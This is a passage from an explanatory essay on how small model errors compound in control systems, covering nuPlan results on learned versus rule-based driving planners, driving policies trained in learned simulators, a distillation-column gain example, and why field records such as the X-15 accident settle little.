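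A good driver supplies few examples of recovering from errors, so Pomerleau made artificial ones. Software shifted and rotated the camera images to show the road as it would look if the van were out of position, and paired each new image with steering that would bring the van back. About twenty years later, DAgger used corrections from an expert instead.

Later learned planners often became very good at forecasting what a human driver would do. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested whether this made them good drivers. Their results come from nuPlan, a benchmark that builds 15-second simulated scenes from recorded traffic, and not from real roads. The forecast score compares a planner's eight-second plan with the human's path. The driving scores come from letting the planner control the car, and they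 usually fall to zero for a scene in which it causes a collision or leaves the road. All the scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Forecast | Driving, other cars replay the recording | Driving, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (fixed rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
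| PDM-Closed (rules, tries 15 plans) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a network) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The best forecaster, PDM-Open, receives only the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, not the positions of other vehicles. In one scene that Dauner and colleagues show, it starts to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually leaves the road.

Adding two seconds of past motion to the input of a simpler version of PDM-Open, without the centre line, raised its forecast score from 69 to 72 but lowered its driving score among reacting cars from 51 to 38. The driving score may have fallen because the past motion in the recordings is that of a competent human, whereas when the planner drives, it includes the planner's own mistakes, which the network may then continue.

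PDM-Hybrid takes the plan from PDM-Closed and lets a network change only the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never uses. This doubled the forecast score from 42 to 84, although the car drove exactly as before. When the network could change the whole plan, the forecast score rose to 87, but the car's driving score when other cars reacted to it dropped from 92 to 58.

Not all of the mismatch comes from growing errors. A rule-based planner that picks a different lane from the human gets a lower forecast score even if it drives well. The benchmark also favours rule-based planners. PDM-Closed chooses among its plans with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the reacting cars follow rules similar to IDM's. All the planners received perfect information about their surroundings. The scores therefore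 show that forecast accuracy is a poor guide to driving, but not that rule-based planners would beat learned ones on a real road.

### Driving systems trained in learned simulators

A learned simulator extends Pomerleau's idea from single images to whole drives, because the policy can make a mistake, see its consequences and practise correcting it. Goff and colleagues' simulator-trained policies had passed every lane test, and they report 40,026 road trips with the policy trained in their world model. Drivers used the system for 52% of the distance but only about 30% of the time, so the cars went roughly two and a half times as fast with it on. This suggests that people used it mainly on fast roads, where steering is often simpler. The policy controlled only the steering, and a human supervised it throughout. In *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai, the company behind the system, describes a later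 version as the first robotics agent trained entirely in a learned simulation, which is a claim about its training rather than its driving performance.

Another system learned to drive from human demonstrations and then practised on rare dangerous situations, such as other cars cutting in. A learned model of road users generated these situations. According to the newsletter kashyap7x, the system drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without manual intervention, including through construction zones and in rain. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate, a run of this length without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average rate as high as one every 67 kilometres. The result also doesn't show how much the simulated practice contributed.

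### A column that is hard to push in one direction

A small model error can also spoil control in a factory without causing a crash. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter component collects at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. Operators can change the boil-up (the flow of vapour rising from the bottom) and the reflux (the condensed liquid sent back down from the top). Lee and colleagues mention the high-purity column as a known example of a system sensitive to model errors.

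A widely used model of such a column, published by Skogestad, Morari and Doyle in 1988, gives the eventual effects of small changes in the two flows. The first two columns of numbers below are its gain matrix, and the third is their sum:

| | Reflux up by 1 | Boil-up up by 1 | Both up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light component in top product | +0.878 | −0.864 | +0.014 |
| Light component in bottom product | +1.082 | −1.096 | −0.014 |

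Raising either flow alone has a strong effect, but it makes one product purer and the other less pure. To purify both, the controller has to raise both flows, and their effects almost cancel. Changing the top by +1 and the bottom by −1 requires an increase of 1/0.014, or about 71.4, in each flow.

If the reflux changes by 1% more than the controller commands and the boil-up by 1% less, the top changes by +2.24 instead of +1 and the bottom by +0.56 instead of −1, so the bottom product becomes less pure. The same errors hardly matter when the controller moves the flows in opposite directions, because the effects of the two flows then add instead of cancelling.

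Feedback can remove almost all of this error if the controller waits for the column to settle, measures both products and applies a second correction. But the column makes a bad product in the meantime, and the next disturbance in the same direction causes the same problem.

An error in the gain matrix can be worse. Suppose the true effect of boil-up on the top product is −0.890 instead of −0.864, a difference of 3%. If a controller uses the original matrix to try to raise the top product by 1 without changing the bottom product, it lowers the top product by 0.025. Every further correction increases the remaining error by 2.5%, so the feedback drives the column away from its target.

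In a real column, the four gains depend on the same flows and concentrations, so they tend to change together, and an error in just one of them is less likely than this example suggests. Errors in valves and flow meters are not linked in this way. The 0.014 is also hard to measure by changing one flow at a time, because a 1% error in either of the large effects is almost as big as their difference. Engineers can measure it better by changing both flows together. According to Lee and colleagues, a main lesson of earlier research is that the design of an experiment should take into account what the controller will later have to do.

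These figures come from a linear model, not from measurements at a plant. They show how a column can become hard to control, but not how often this happens in industry.

### Why field records settle so little

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the loss of the X-15-3 the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident is weak evidence about the risk of such systems. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96 adaptive controller. If every flight had been equally dangerous, a single fatal accident would still have had a 33% chance of occurring on one of those 65 flights.

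The accident also had several causes that depended on each other. Without the arcing, the automatic thrusters would probably have worked normally. With a warning light, Adams might have noticed that they were off, and with a lower gain after the spin, he might have recovered. Since removing any one of these problems could have saved the aircraft, we can't use the record to assign a definite share of the blame to the adaptive system. Official accounts also differ on basic facts such as the time of the breakup, which is more than ten minutes after launch in the NASA biography but less than five in the timeline by Barshi and colleagues.

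Safeguards stop errors early, which makes the errors harder to study. NASA found that X-15 pilots generally didn't notice failed electronic components, because backup circuits, automatic monitors and the adaptive gain compensated for them. A count of pilots' complaints would have missed most of these faults. Supervised driving has the same problem when a human takes over before a drift becomes dangerous.

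A simulator can estimate what would have happened without the safeguard. Waymo (2026), for instance, uses a learned simulator to test whether its car could have safely driven on instead of yielding. The company says the images stay realistic even when the simulated route differs greatly from the recorded one. But the result also depends on how other road users would have reacted, which a learned simulator can also get wrong.

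Many failures probably never become public. The X-15 accident left an unusually full record because it killed a pilot in a government research programme that transmitted flight data to the ground. A factory that returns to manual control because an automatic controller performs badly has little reason to publish the data, and a company can choose which of its test drives to report. Published cases therefore likely overrepresent disasters and successes relative to the ordinary failures that would show how often small errors grow.
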